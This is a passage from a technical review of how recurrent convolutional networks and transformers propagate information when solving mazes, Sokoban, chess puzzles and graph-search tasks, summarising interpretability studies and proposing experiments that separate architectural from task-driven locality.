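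The front moves at close to the architecture's maximum speed. The example has 40 bits, and the last answer depends on the first bit, 39 places away. Each pass contains four convolutions, and four more lie outside the repeated block, so the ninth pass is the first in which the last answer can depend on the first bit. The network's output for the final bits settled in the eleventh pass. In Sokoban, by contrast, plans grew well below the maximum speed.

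A chess piece can cross the whole board in one move. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 600,000 easier puzzles to mark the squares a piece should move from and to. In their plotted example, the output assigns equal confidence to every square after the first pass and hardly changes until the fifteenth. It then marks several destinations for a rook and an alternative move for the queen. Later passes narrow these down to a single move, and no front moves across the output at any stage.

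The chess network is fully convolutional, so information has to travel locally inside it, but its visible pattern is very different from the one in mazes. This suggests that repeating a small kernel is not enough to make a visible wave likely on every task. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single example of the network's outputs, and the internal channels might look more wave-like.

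Bush and colleagues kept DRC(3,3) but changed the game to Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Their usual probe for the agent's future steps found little. A version limited to the next 16 steps did better and showed connected paths that developed over time. Unlike in Sokoban, the agent seemed to plan only as far as a nearby goal, such as a power pill, and often changed large parts of its plan. These preliminary results show that the game affects how far ahead the agent plans and how stable the plan is. Because movement in Mini PacMan is as local as in Sokoban, they cannot show what happens without local rules.

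Boxworld, another of Guez and colleagues' tasks, is less local. The agent collects coloured keys, and each key opens a box of the same colour, which can be anywhere on the board. Using a key on the wrong box can make the level unsolvable, so the agent has to match colours across the board before it chooses a route. After 200 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved about 80% of levels, compared with about 50% for the best ResNet. After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved nearly all of them.

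A recurrent convolutional network can therefore learn a task in which some important relations do not depend on distance. The published results cover success rates but not internal activity, so they do not show whether plans in this network grow along the floor, jump from one box to a distant one of the same colour, or do both.

### A parallel dispute about image generators

Researchers disagree about a similar question in diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates how to change every pixel to make the image more probable. For a finite set of training images, the exact answer has a simple form. The change at pixel x is proportional to

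Σₖ Wₖ · ( a·φₖ(x) − φ(x) ),

where φ is the current noisy image, φₖ is training image k, and a is a factor that depends on the stage of the process. The weight Wₖ is the probability that φ is a noisy version of image k. As the noise falls, one weight comes to dominate, and the process ends by reproducing a training image. Trained models often produce new images instead, so they must depart from the exact answer in some way.

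*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) derives from convolution how a model produces images that differ from its training images. It calculates the best possible estimate for a network in which each pixel's change depends only on the surrounding patch and the same rule applies everywhere. This estimate weights patches from all positions in the training images by comparing them with the patch around the pixel. Distant parts of the picture can therefore follow different training images, producing a new mosaic of familiar patches.

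This calculation predicts the individual images that trained convolutional networks produce. The median r², a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matching network on each of four datasets. It was about 0.77 on one of those datasets for networks that also use attention.

Lukoianov and colleagues, in *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*, derive the locality from correlations in the training data instead. A simple calculation shows how data can have this effect without any convolution. Take a long row of pixels, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, where the correlation between pixels k places apart is 0.9ᵏ. Add independent noise with variance s to every pixel. The best linear way to recover the original values multiplies the noisy row by the matrix

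C (C + sI)⁻¹,

where C contains the correlations and I is the identity matrix. Every pixel is allowed to influence every other. With s = 1, the best weights are nonetheless 0.22 for the pixel itself, 0.14 for each neighbour and 0.09 for each pixel two places away, and they continue to shrink with distance. A fully connected linear network that trained to the optimum would learn these local weights from the data.

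The weights also depend on the amount of noise. With s = 0.1, they are 0.59, 0.15 and 0.04, so the best estimate draws on a smaller neighbourhood. Kamb and Ganguli calibrate the patch size in their theory for each stage of the process, and the patches shrink as it moves from coarse structure to fine detail. The network's reach cannot explain this, because its kernels stay the same throughout. A change in the noise can explain it, which favours the explanation from data for the size of the patches.

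Convolution better explains why a patch can appear somewhere new, because it applies one rule at every position. But the effect varies between architectures. On face images, the version with one rule everywhere best predicted the ResNets, while a version with different rules for different positions was a better fit for the UNets, which are also convolutional.

In both disputes, the architecture and the data favour local computation. Neighbouring pixels are correlated in ordinary images, neighbouring squares are connected in mazes, and a convolution computes each output from neighbouring inputs. An explanation based on either the architecture or the data would therefore predict a good match between a convolutional network and a local theory.

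### Varying the architecture and the task separately

An experiment that separates these explanations needs tasks in which the squares next to each other in the image are not the ones directly connected in the problem. It also needs at least two recurrent architectures, one convolutional and one without built-in neighbourhoods, such as a fully connected or attention-based network. None of the studies above varies both the task and the architecture in this way while tracking how activity spreads.

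One suitable task is a scrambled maze, with the same random rearrangement of squares applied to every maze in training and testing. The underlying problem does not change, since the same squares still connect to each other, but they are no longer side by side. On an eight-by-eight board, two formerly adjacent squares end up 3.75 squares apart on average, counting diagonal steps as one. A signal following a 34-step corridor would need about 128 layers of 3×3 convolution instead of 34. A shared kernel would also have to send the signal in a different direction from almost every square.

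A network without built-in neighbourhoods should learn the scrambled maze as well as the ordinary one, because the two are the same problem with the inputs relabelled. If it doesn't, the experimenter has overlooked something in the set-up that favours the original layout.

A second task adds teleporters to ordinary mazes. Two squares carry the same mark, and stepping onto one takes the agent to the other. Their positions change from maze to maze, so the network cannot memorize the connection. A flood fill should now jump across the board when it reaches a teleporter. In a network made only of small convolutions, the signal would still have to cross the squares in between, probably in a separate channel.

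The DRC has a quicker way to pass information between paired teleporters, because its pooled summary can indicate that the flood has reached one of them. The other teleporter's square could receive this signal at the next tick. An experiment on teleporters should therefore include a DRC without pool-and-inject.

To measure the spreading, the experimenter could move the goal and record the first update, t, at which the decoded route changes at each square. Two distances might predict t: p, the distance from the goal in the picture, and q, the number of moves from the goal through the maze. The comparison is then

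t = α + β·p + γ·q.

A large β means that delays depend on distance across the picture, as expected if the architecture were responsible, while a large γ means that they depend on the connections in the maze, regardless of the picture. Ordinary mazes are less useful for separating these effects because every step along a corridor is also a step across the picture.

| Network | Ordinary maze | Scrambled maze | Maze with teleporters |
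|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, small convolutions only | Front follows corridors, which either explanation predicts | Learning is difficult, and any signal has to cross the picture | Front reappears at the far teleporter after a delay that grows with p |
| Recurrent, no built-in neighbourhoods | Front follows corridors if the task favours local updates | Same result as for the ordinary maze, once the squares are back in order | Front can jump at once |

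The second row's results would be the most informative. If activity in a network without built-in neighbourhoods spread along the maze's connections one step at a time, the task would be enough to produce the pattern. If the network solved the mazes without this step-by-step spread, that would be evidence that convolution is responsible.

A failure of the convolutional network on scrambled mazes would be harder to interpret. It would confirm that convolution suits ordinary mazes, but there would be no learned solution to examine. The network might still learn the task on smaller mazes, since it would have enough channels to collect the whole board at each square.

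The experiment would take little computing time. Schwarzschild and colleagues' maze networks each took about seven hours to train on a single graphics card that was already ordinary in 2021. At that rate, five runs of two architectures on three kinds of maze would take 210 hours, or just under nine days.

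## How do transformers without recurrence find paths?

The experiment proposed above needs a network without built-in neighbourhoods. A transformer is the obvious candidate because it uses attention instead of convolution, so it has no small kernel. The transformers in this section also have no recurrence, since each layer runs once with its own weights. Some still build routes over successive layers, but the best-understood ones join ever longer segments instead of extending a front one step at a time.

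### Attention and convolution

A transformer treats its input as a set of positions, also called tokens. On a board, each square can be one position. Position i holds a list of numbers xᵢ, and an attention head multiplies this list by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head then computes

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

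xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σⱼ a(i, j) · vⱼ.

For each i, the weights a(i, j) add up to 1, and they are largest where the key at j matches the query at i. A layer usually combines several heads and then applies the same small feed-forward network to each position separately.

Attention, like convolution, shares weights across positions, since every position uses the same query, key and value matrices. But how much one position contributes to another depends on what the two positions contain, so it is recomputed for every input, and any pair of positions can have a large weight. In a convolution, that contribution depends only on the offset between the positions, stays fixed after training and is zero outside a small patch. On a board of 64 squares, each attention head computes 4,096 of these pairwise weights.

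Attention also lacks a built-in grid. Reordering the squares in the input reorders the outputs in the same way and doesn't otherwise change them. A transformer therefore has information about which squares are adjacent only if the input contains position codes, numbers that mark where each square is.

With suitable position codes, a head can learn to attend only to the square on the left, and nine heads, each attending to a different relative position, can replicate a three-by-three kernel. A transformer could therefore learn local propagation. Step 5 of the argument is only that the architecture doesn't force it to.

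### A path of 64 steps

In a corridor with 64 steps between the start and the goal, a flood fill that advances one step per update takes 64 updates from one end, or 32 if it starts from both ends and meets in the middle.

Joining segments is much faster. Let each square store a pointer, the name of another square further along the corridor. At first, the pointer leads one step ahead. In each round, every square replaces its pointer with the pointer of the square it points to:

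p′(v) = p( p(v) ).

The pointers then lead 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps ahead, so six rounds connect the start to the goal. If the goal points to itself, pointers that would go past it stop there.

| Steps from the goal | Updates with flood fill from the goal | Rounds with joining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 3–4 | 2 |
| 5–8 | 5–8 | 3 |
| 9–16 | 9–16 | 4 |
| 17–32 | 17–32 | 5 |
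| 33–64 | 33–64 | 6 |

One attention head can carry out a round. The query at v is the name of the square v points to. Each square has its name as its key and its pointer as its value, so the head copies the pointer from that square to v, however far apart the two are on the board. A convolution would have to carry the pointer across the squares in between, which takes more layers the farther apart the two squares are.

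A real maze has branches, so a square has no single next square to point to. Instead, each square can store the set of squares it can reach within a certain number of steps, then expand that set by adding the sets stored at the squares on its edge. Attention suits this well because merging sets only requires adding lists of numbers and clipping the result. The drawback is memory use, since each square may need to store a number for every other square.

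### How many layers does joining need?

Theorists have used this idea to prove results about depth. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that requires k jumps through a string of letters. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a, and the most recent earlier a is followed by b, so b is the answer for one jump. The most recent b before that one is followed by c, so c is the answer for two. Following the jumps one at a time would take k rounds, but the paper proves that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers is enough, or eight layers for 64 jumps.

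For general graphs, Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with depth proportional to log D can identify which vertices are connected, where D is the largest distance between connected vertices. They also prove that much shallower transformers of moderate width cannot do this if a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds. The conjecture is that the number of rounds needed to distinguish one large ring from two rings of half the size grows with the logarithm of the size. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends both results to related tasks, such as detecting cycles and testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges.

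Sanford and colleagues show that a graph network that passes messages only along edges needs a depth that grows as a power of the graph's size, unless it is very wide. They also show that a transformer loses its advantage on the jumping task when its attention covers only a sliding window plus a few positions visible to all. It then needs either k layers or much more width or attention. Restricting the range of attention can therefore bring back the need for many sequential steps.

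Logarithmic growth doesn't guarantee a small number of layers on a small board. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that d layers are enough for any graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) vertices. For 64 vertices, that is 32 layers, the same as the number of updates needed to flood a 64-step path from both ends. For 1,024 vertices, it is 40 layers, whereas a flood could need hundreds of updates. These are upper bounds on the number of layers needed, so fewer may be enough.

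Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Connectivity*, found an exact limit for a simplified transformer.

The transformer starts from a table A with a 1 for every pair of adjacent vertices and for each vertex paired with itself. An entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when a route of at most k steps connects the two vertices. With the simplest weights, the first layer multiplies three copies of A to give A³, and the second multiplies three copies of A³ to give A⁹. L layers therefore cover distances up to 3ᴸ, so four layers cover 81 steps, more than enough for the 64-step path. No choice of nonnegative weights handles every graph with distances longer than 3ᴸ.

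### What small transformers learn

Training doesn't always find a short construction when one exists, as the Game of Life experiments showed for convolutions, but it did on the jumping task. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on up to 16 jumps. Four layers handled up to four jumps, five layers up to eight and six layers up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also matched intermediate results in the construction.

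*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on graph search. Its network receives a start vertex, a goal vertex and a list of one-way connections between numbered vertices, with no cycles. It has to output the next vertex on a route to the goal. The connections come in random order, so neighbouring positions in the input don't correspond to neighbouring vertices in the graph, and a wave can't trace a path by spreading across the input as it could across an image.

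Random graphs make poor training data for this task because the goal is usually only one or two steps away. Saparov and colleagues therefore built "balanced" examples, spread evenly over how far the network must look ahead. Simple shortcuts do not work on these examples. A six-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on 883 million of them with up to 41 vertices, solved new ones almost perfectly. The same network trained on ordinary random graphs did badly when it had to look far ahead.

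To find out how the network did it, the researchers analysed individual inputs in four steps:

1. They changed each attention weight in turn, to zero or to a large value, and kept those that affected the answer or an important weight in a later layer.
2. For each important weight, they changed the vertex names and position codes in the input to see which of them it depended on.
3. They traced these dependencies from the first layer to the last, which gave a diagram of how information reached the answer.
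4. They checked whether the diagram contained an unbroken chain of merges along the route from start to goal.

The diagrams showed path merging, in which each vertex stores either a set of vertices it can reach or a set of vertices that can reach it. If vertex 1 stores {1, 2, 3} and vertex 3 stores {3, 4, 5}, attention copies the second set to vertex 1, which then stores {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. All vertices do this in parallel, and the range of a set can double in each layer. Path merging appeared in almost all the examples analyzed in trained networks, but not in an untrained network of the same design.

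The trained network did not always merge the largest sets available. Training created little need for this, since five doublings cover 32 steps and the longest training examples needed only 20. This may explain why a network trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could also look 13 or 14 steps ahead, but no further. The learned method was faster than one step per layer, but it was not a general doubling rule.

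Although the method needs few layers, learning became unreliable on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs with up to 31 vertices, larger networks did not reliably need less training. Letting the network write out intermediate steps reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still had difficulty with larger graphs.

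Ye and colleagues offer one reason why training fails. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices to predict which pairs were connected by a path. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten vertices. Vertices in the same chain are at most nine steps apart, a distance two layers can handle. But the networks had learned to treat vertices with many edges as connected to each other, which usually works on random graphs.

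In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data*, Ye and colleagues prove that, for the simplified transformer, training graphs with distances up to 3ᴸ favour the multiplication method, while a large share of graphs with longer distances favours the shortcut. The remedy is to leave out the graphs with longer distances, which made ordinary transformers learn the multiplication method too.

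A transformer can also avoid searching. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained networks on pairs of vertices from one fixed graph, with the connections left out of the input. In one kind of graph, the vertices form a grid and every connection leads towards higher coordinates. One vertex can reach another exactly when none of its coordinates is larger than the other's, so comparing coordinates gives the answer however long the route is. Transformers learned this well, especially on grids with few dimensions. They had much more trouble with graphs made of many separate chains, where no such simple comparison works. The result shows that a transformer can succeed on a grid without any spreading, whether by single steps or by doubling, although a maze with walls doesn't allow this shortcut.

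### Depth-first search in written steps

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies a transformer that has to perform depth-first search, writing out one vertex at a time. Each written vertex becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model has an external record of the vertices it has visited, although its layers do not repeat within a step.

Two layers are enough for a transformer to find a path. The first copies information from the preceding token, so that each connection in the list holds the names of both its ends. The second has two heads. One gives a score of about c₁ to each vertex that the current vertex leads to, and cancels the score of any already visited. The other gives a score of about c₂ to the vertex the model would return to. Since c₁ is larger than c₂, the model turns back only when the current vertex leads to no unvisited ones.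 With a single layer, the product of the number of heads, the width and the precision would have to grow with the square of the number of vertices, whereas with two layers it grows only slightly faster than the number of vertices.

Further layers let the model check whether a branch leads to the goal before entering it. With k layers, where k is at least three, it can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. Eight layers give 33 steps and nine give 65, so the 64-step path needs nine. The model again uses path merging, and each added layer doubles the radius of the stored sets.

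Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can find the search rule, but only for the two-layer model and under narrow conditions. Training adjusts only the matrices that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. The rest of the model, including what those heads copy and output, is fixed in advance. All training examples use the same small graph with its vertices renamed, every renaming is equally likely, and the initial weights have a special form. Under these conditions, the model learns to search any directed graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

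The proof covers step-by-step search with a written record. The doubling look-ahead was built by hand, so Saparov and colleagues' networks are still better evidence that training can produce something like doubling inside the layers, though they also show that it does so unreliably.

### A maze solution that appears all at once

In *TACIT*, Medeiros (2026) trained a transformer on a million pairs of images. Each pair shows the same maze before and after its solution is drawn in red. The mazes have no loops and measure from 11×11 to 31×31 squares. The network has eight layers and about 20 million weights. It divides each 64×64-pixel image into 64 patches and receives a two-dimensional position code for each patch.

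The network does not draw the solution in a single run. If x₀ is the unsolved maze and x₁ the solved one, training uses blends of the two,

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁,

with t between 0 and 1. Given a blend and the value of t, the network has to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. To solve a new maze, it starts from the unsolved image, adds a fraction of the predicted difference, runs again on the result and continues until t reaches 1.

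Medeiros followed 20 mazes through 50 of these steps. The share of path pixels counted as correct was zero up to t = 0.68, 24.8% at t = 0.70 and 99.6% at t = 0.72. In all 20 mazes, the start, middle and end of the path appeared at the same step. Medeiros concludes that the network perceives the solution as a whole and that the result rules out sequential construction.

However, the order of appearance reveals little about how the network found the path. Each generation step runs all eight layers, and the plotted images show only each step's output. The network could flood the maze, fill dead ends or merge paths within those layers, and the images would not show the order in which it did so. The plots of Bansal and colleagues' maze network are different because each plotted step is one more pass of the repeated block, which continues the same computation.

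The training method alone would also make the path appear all at once. The correct difference x₁ − x₀ is the same at every t and contains the whole path, so an accurate network has to work out the full solution in its first run, when its input is only the unsolved maze. After that, the image contains a faint copy of the answer, which the network can strengthen. Every path pixel changes from white to red at the same rate. Its green and blue values are 1 − t, so they are 0.30 at t = 0.70 and 0.28 at t = 0.72. If a pixel counted as red once these values fell below 0.3, every path pixel in every maze would count as red at about t = 0.70, however the network found the path.

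Three of Medeiros's other findings fit this explanation. The path appeared at exactly the same t in all 20 mazes, although a search should take longer in some than in others. A faint pink often marked the whole path before t = 0.3, well before any pixel counted as correct. Five generation steps produced almost the same paths as 100, with overlap scores of 0.969 and 0.973 out of 1, so most of the steps contribute little to finding the route.

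To learn the order of computation, a researcher would have to look inside the first run. They could train a probe after each of the eight layers to predict which patches the path crosses, then check whether the probes can identify patches near the path's ends at earlier layers than those in the middle. Medeiros leaves the analysis of individual layers to future work.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

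*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the layers of the transformer that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights and treats each of the 64 squares as one position in its input. The engine normally combines it with an external search program, but the study ran the network alone, once per board.

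The test used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has a single best line of play, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

The researchers made a small change to each board that altered the best move, then copied the network's activity at one square from the changed board into a run on the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activity at the square where the third move ends reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares had less than a third of that effect on the logarithm of the odds. The square with the changed piece mattered most in earlier layers, and the square where the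 first move ends mattered most in later layers.

One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information directly from the third move's square to the first move's, so the information doesn't have to pass through the squares in between. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing that weight would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

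A probe could also identify with 92% accuracy the square where the third move ends, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. This comparison with an untrained network, which the Sokoban probes lack, shows that most of the information about future moves comes from training.

Of the network's 360 heads, 78 attend mostly along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Preventing the heads for the piece that makes the third move from passing on information from its destination greatly reduced the odds of the correct first move in 60% of the puzzles tested. However, the position code already lists, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The designers therefore gave the network part of the game's structure, so the heads are not clean evidence that the task alone produces such patterns.

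Jenner and colleagues did not identify the full algorithm or test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat better than probes on a random network. The head in the twelfth layer also appears to carry information back from these later moves. In 609 puzzles with two lines of about equal strength, disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This suggests that the network compares the two lines, although Cruz notes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

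Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage after every layer to see which move ranked highest at that point. In one puzzle, the top-ranked moves changed from queen moves to captures, then to checks, and finally to the winning sacrifice. In general, the move rankings in the middle layers bore almost no relation to the final ranking. The answer did not build up steadily from layer to layer, even though other tests found look-ahead in the same layers.

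In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Information about the later moves was still present and affected the odds, but late layers shifted the output toward safer moves. Counteracting this shift restored the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles. As with TACIT, the output did not reliably show what the layers had computed.

### What would replace the wave

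A fixed number of layers limits how far step-by-step spreading can go. In a network with eight layers, a flood that advances one step per layer covers eight steps from one end or 16 from both. A method that doubles its reach at each layer covers up to 256. If the network reliably finds routes much longer than 16 steps, with long side branches that rule out quick dead-end filling, it cannot be using one-step spreading alone. Short routes do not distinguish the two methods, because eight layers are enough for both.

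Joining would still connect nearby vertices in earlier layers than distant ones. In the test proposed in the previous section, the delay should then grow with the logarithm of the number of moves and have little relation to distance across the picture. Lengthening a route from eight moves to 64 would add three layers, whereas a flood from one end would need 56 more updates.

| Part of the wave-like pattern | Expected in a transformer that runs once? | What to look for instead |
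|---|---|---|
| Delay grows with distance across the picture | No, unless heads learn to attend to adjacent squares | Strong attention between distant squares that the problem connects |
| Route grows by one step per update | Only if routes are short enough for the number of layers | Stored segments that roughly double in length |
| Fronts start from a few places, such as boxes or goals | Not with path merging | Segments that form at every vertex in parallel |
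| The same rule applies at every update | No, since each layer has its own weights | Layers and heads with different roles |
| Longer computation extends the route | No, since the number of layers is fixed | Failures beyond a certain distance, or shortcuts such as counting connections |

The evidence for these replacements is uneven. Direct analysis of small trained networks supports path merging. The chess results show long-range connections between future moves, but they don't show doubling. No one has yet traced the order of computation inside TACIT, the only one of these transformers that solves mazes from images.

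## Does recurrence make transformers spread information locally?

The maze and Sokoban networks with visible fronts mostly combine a small kernel with repeated layers. A recurrent transformer, also called a looped transformer, has no such kernel. It applies the same attention layers repeatedly to one evolving state, and any square can affect any other within a single layer. If information still spread from square to square, a small kernel could not be the cause. The trained transformers depend on attention to both nearby and distant squares, and their routes mostly appear within the first two passes.

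### Three transformers with two states

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a recurrent transformer known as HRM. It has a low-level state L, which changes often, and a high-level state H, which changes less often. Each state holds 512 numbers for every square of the maze. With x for the encoded maze, the updates are roughly

L ← f_L( L + H + x )

H ← f_H( H + L ),

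where f_L and f_H are separate transformers with four layers each. One pass consists of two L updates and an H update, followed by the same three again, which makes 24 attention layers. The network runs for up to 16 passes, and its answer comes from H. Wang and colleagues describe H as the module for slow, abstract planning and L as the one for fast, detailed computation.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), uses a single two-layer transformer for both updates. The two kinds of update differ only in whether the input includes the encoded maze. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets the states more simply, with H as the encoded current answer and L as working memory. A third model, Asymmetric Input Recurrence (AIR), from *One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026), also shares one transformer between the updates, but with four layers and HRM's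 training method.

All three models learn from 1,000 mazes of 30×30 squares, each with a shortest route longer than 110 steps. HRM marks every square correctly in 74.5% of 1,000 new mazes, TRM in 85.3% and AIR in 71.0%.

The networks receive the maze as a single row of 900 squares. A square's left and right neighbours are next to it in this row, but the squares above and below are 30 places away. Position codes let attention depend on how far apart two places are, so a network can learn that 30 places means "directly below". The architecture doesn't favour 30 over 29 or 31, so the network has to learn during training which squares are above and below each other.

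### Recurrence without a kernel

Recurrence makes a large difference to accuracy. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained several models on the same data. A network without recurrence solved 8.0% of the mazes, while the recurrent models HRM and TRM solved 71.1% and 80.0%. URM, a relative of TRM that adds a small convolution among other changes, solved 80.2%, so the convolution brought no clear benefit on these mazes.

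But recurrence also needs a suitable way to combine information from different squares. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's attention with fully connected layers across the 900 positions and kept the recurrence. This version solved none of the mazes, although the same change raised accuracy on 9×9 Sudoku puzzles from 74.7% to 87.4%. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of squares, 810,000 in all, so it has to learn separately for each place on the board how corridors connect. With only 1,000 training mazes, the model may have needed the weight sharing that attention and convolution provide.

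Shakhvalieva and colleagues also tested the Game of Life, where the network receives a starting grid and a number k and must produce the grid after k steps. The game's rules let information move at most one cell per step. TRM solved 7.1% of the examples, no better than the 8.2% of a network without recurrence. URM, which has a convolution, solved 55.4%. But their own model reached 66.1% without convolution. It limits how much each update can change the state, and they trained it on larger batches. Its accuracy barely fell on harder test sets, some of which required up to ten more steps than any training example.

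TRM's failure shows that a recurrent model trained on a local task may not learn a local rule. The last model's success suggests that unstable training was a bigger obstacle than the missing kernel. Similarly, changing the non-linear function made Life learnable for small convolutional networks.

### Disturbing one square

Accuracy does not show how information travels inside a network. To measure this, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added random noise to the internal values at one square of the route and recorded how much the values at each route square changed. Their score is

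locality = (change at nearby squares) / (change at all squares).

"Nearby" squares are the disturbed square and the two squares one step away from it along the route. These are three of about 115 squares on the route, so an even spread would give a score of 0.026.

In TRM, a disturbance within H scored 0.580 and a disturbance within L scored 0.032, barely above chance. HRM scored 0.373 within H. These figures seem to reverse the idea that H handles the global plan and L the local details. But the concentration in TRM did not last. The effect of H on H in a later cycle scored 0.039, so by then the change had spread over almost the whole route.

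The score has two weaknesses as a measure of local propagation. Because it counts the disturbed square, it does not distinguish information that moves to a neighbour from information that stays where it is. A transformer layer adds its result to a square's old values, so much of any disturbance will stay in place even if no information moves. Many faint changes far away can also add up to more than a strong change nearby. If the three nearby squares change by 10 in total and the other 112 change by 0.1 each, the score is 10/21.2, or 0.47.

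A second measurement in the same study illustrates the first weakness. For very small changes, Miyanishi and Morimura calculated how much of the influence on a square comes from that same square. In TRM the share was 0.576 for L updates and 0.701 for H updates, so by this measure both are local. The larger noise in the main test, however, spread almost evenly from L. The researchers conclude that a state's locality varies with the task, the size of the disturbance and the time step.

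They suggest that the shift from local changes to a global solution is tied to recurrence, because they did not find this shift in a model of indoor 3D scenes. But that model also differs in task, size and kind of input. A better control would be a transformer trained on the same mazes with separate weights in each layer. Attention along possible moves does not require recurrence, as the chess network in the previous section shows.

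### Restricting attention

Shen and colleagues examined attention directly in AIR and found that L updates attend more to nearby squares than H updates do, in every layer and for every neighbourhood size tested. The difference is largest for the four squares directly above, below, left and right. The squares above and below are 30 places away in the input, so the network must have learned at least part of this locality from the mazes.

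To test whether the network relies on it, the researchers restricted attention in trained networks without changing any weights. In some tests, each square could attend only to the 5×5 window around it. In others, it could attend to everything except that window, or only to the same number of randomly chosen squares. The table gives averages over five networks.

| Restriction | Squares correct | Mazes solved exactly |
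|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 71.0% |
| L attends only to the 5×5 window | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| L cannot attend to the window | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| L attends only to a random set | 84.6% | 0.0% |
| H attends only to the 5×5 window | 98.6% | 55.4% |
| H cannot attend to the window | 98.9% | 68.5% |

A route of just over 110 squares takes up about an eighth of the board, so an answer that left out the whole route but got everything else right would have about 87% of squares correct. L leads to worse answers than that when it can't use nearby squares. Restricting it to nearby squares gives much better answers but almost never a complete solution, so the trained network needs both nearby and distant squares.

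The 1.6% result occurs because the network's weights developed with distant squares available, and the restriction removes something those weights use. Information could still cross the board with 5×5 windows. It can move two squares per layer, so the 16 layers of L updates in a pass could carry it 32 squares through L alone, and the opposite edges are only 29 squares apart. Convolutional networks solve even larger mazes with smaller windows. A network trained from the start with 5×5 windows might do well, but Shen and colleagues did not train one.

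The smaller effects for H are harder to compare because the researchers restricted all four L updates in each pass but only one of the two H updates. They left the last H update unrestricted to avoid directly disturbing the answer, which comes from H. Confining the other H update to nearby squares still lowered performance by 15.6 percentage points, while barring it from nearby squares had no clear effect. H seems to depend more on distant squares than on nearby ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the disturbance test on TRM.

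### Why the studies assign locality to different states

Miyanishi and Morimura find that H is more local than L, while Shen and colleagues find the opposite. The results may not conflict, because one study measures where a disturbance ends up and the other measures where attention goes, and these can differ even within a single update.

Suppose an H update spreads its attention evenly over all 900 squares and adds the result to each square's old values. A disturbance of size 1 then stays at full size in its own square and reaches every other square at 1/900 of that size. On a route of 115 squares, the locality score is

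(1 + 3/900) / (1 + 115/900) ≈ 0.89.

Attention here is about as global as it can be, yet the disturbance test gives a highly local result. Conversely, local attention can carry a disturbance away from its source. If an L update attends sharply to the next square along the corridor, it passes the disturbance on at nearly full size, and each further layer can pass it on again.

The studies also define "nearby" differently. The disturbance test measures distance in steps along the route, while the attention test uses a window on the picture, which includes squares on the far side of walls. Neither study separates these two kinds of distance, as the experiment with scrambled mazes and teleporters would.

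Training could also explain part of the difference. It adjusts all the updates in the last cycle of a pass in TRM, but only the last L update and the last H update in HRM and AIR. In HRM, the measurement with very small changes gives 0.331 for L and 0.225 for H, so L is the more local state, as in AIR. But in the main noise test on HRM, H is at least as local as L. Applying both methods to the same trained network would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods and how much from the models.

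Whichever explanation is right, the names "high-level" and "low-level" are poor evidence of what the states do. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared separate transformers for H and L with a shared one of equal total size. The shared transformer did better on mazes, and the separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku.

### Most routes appear within two passes

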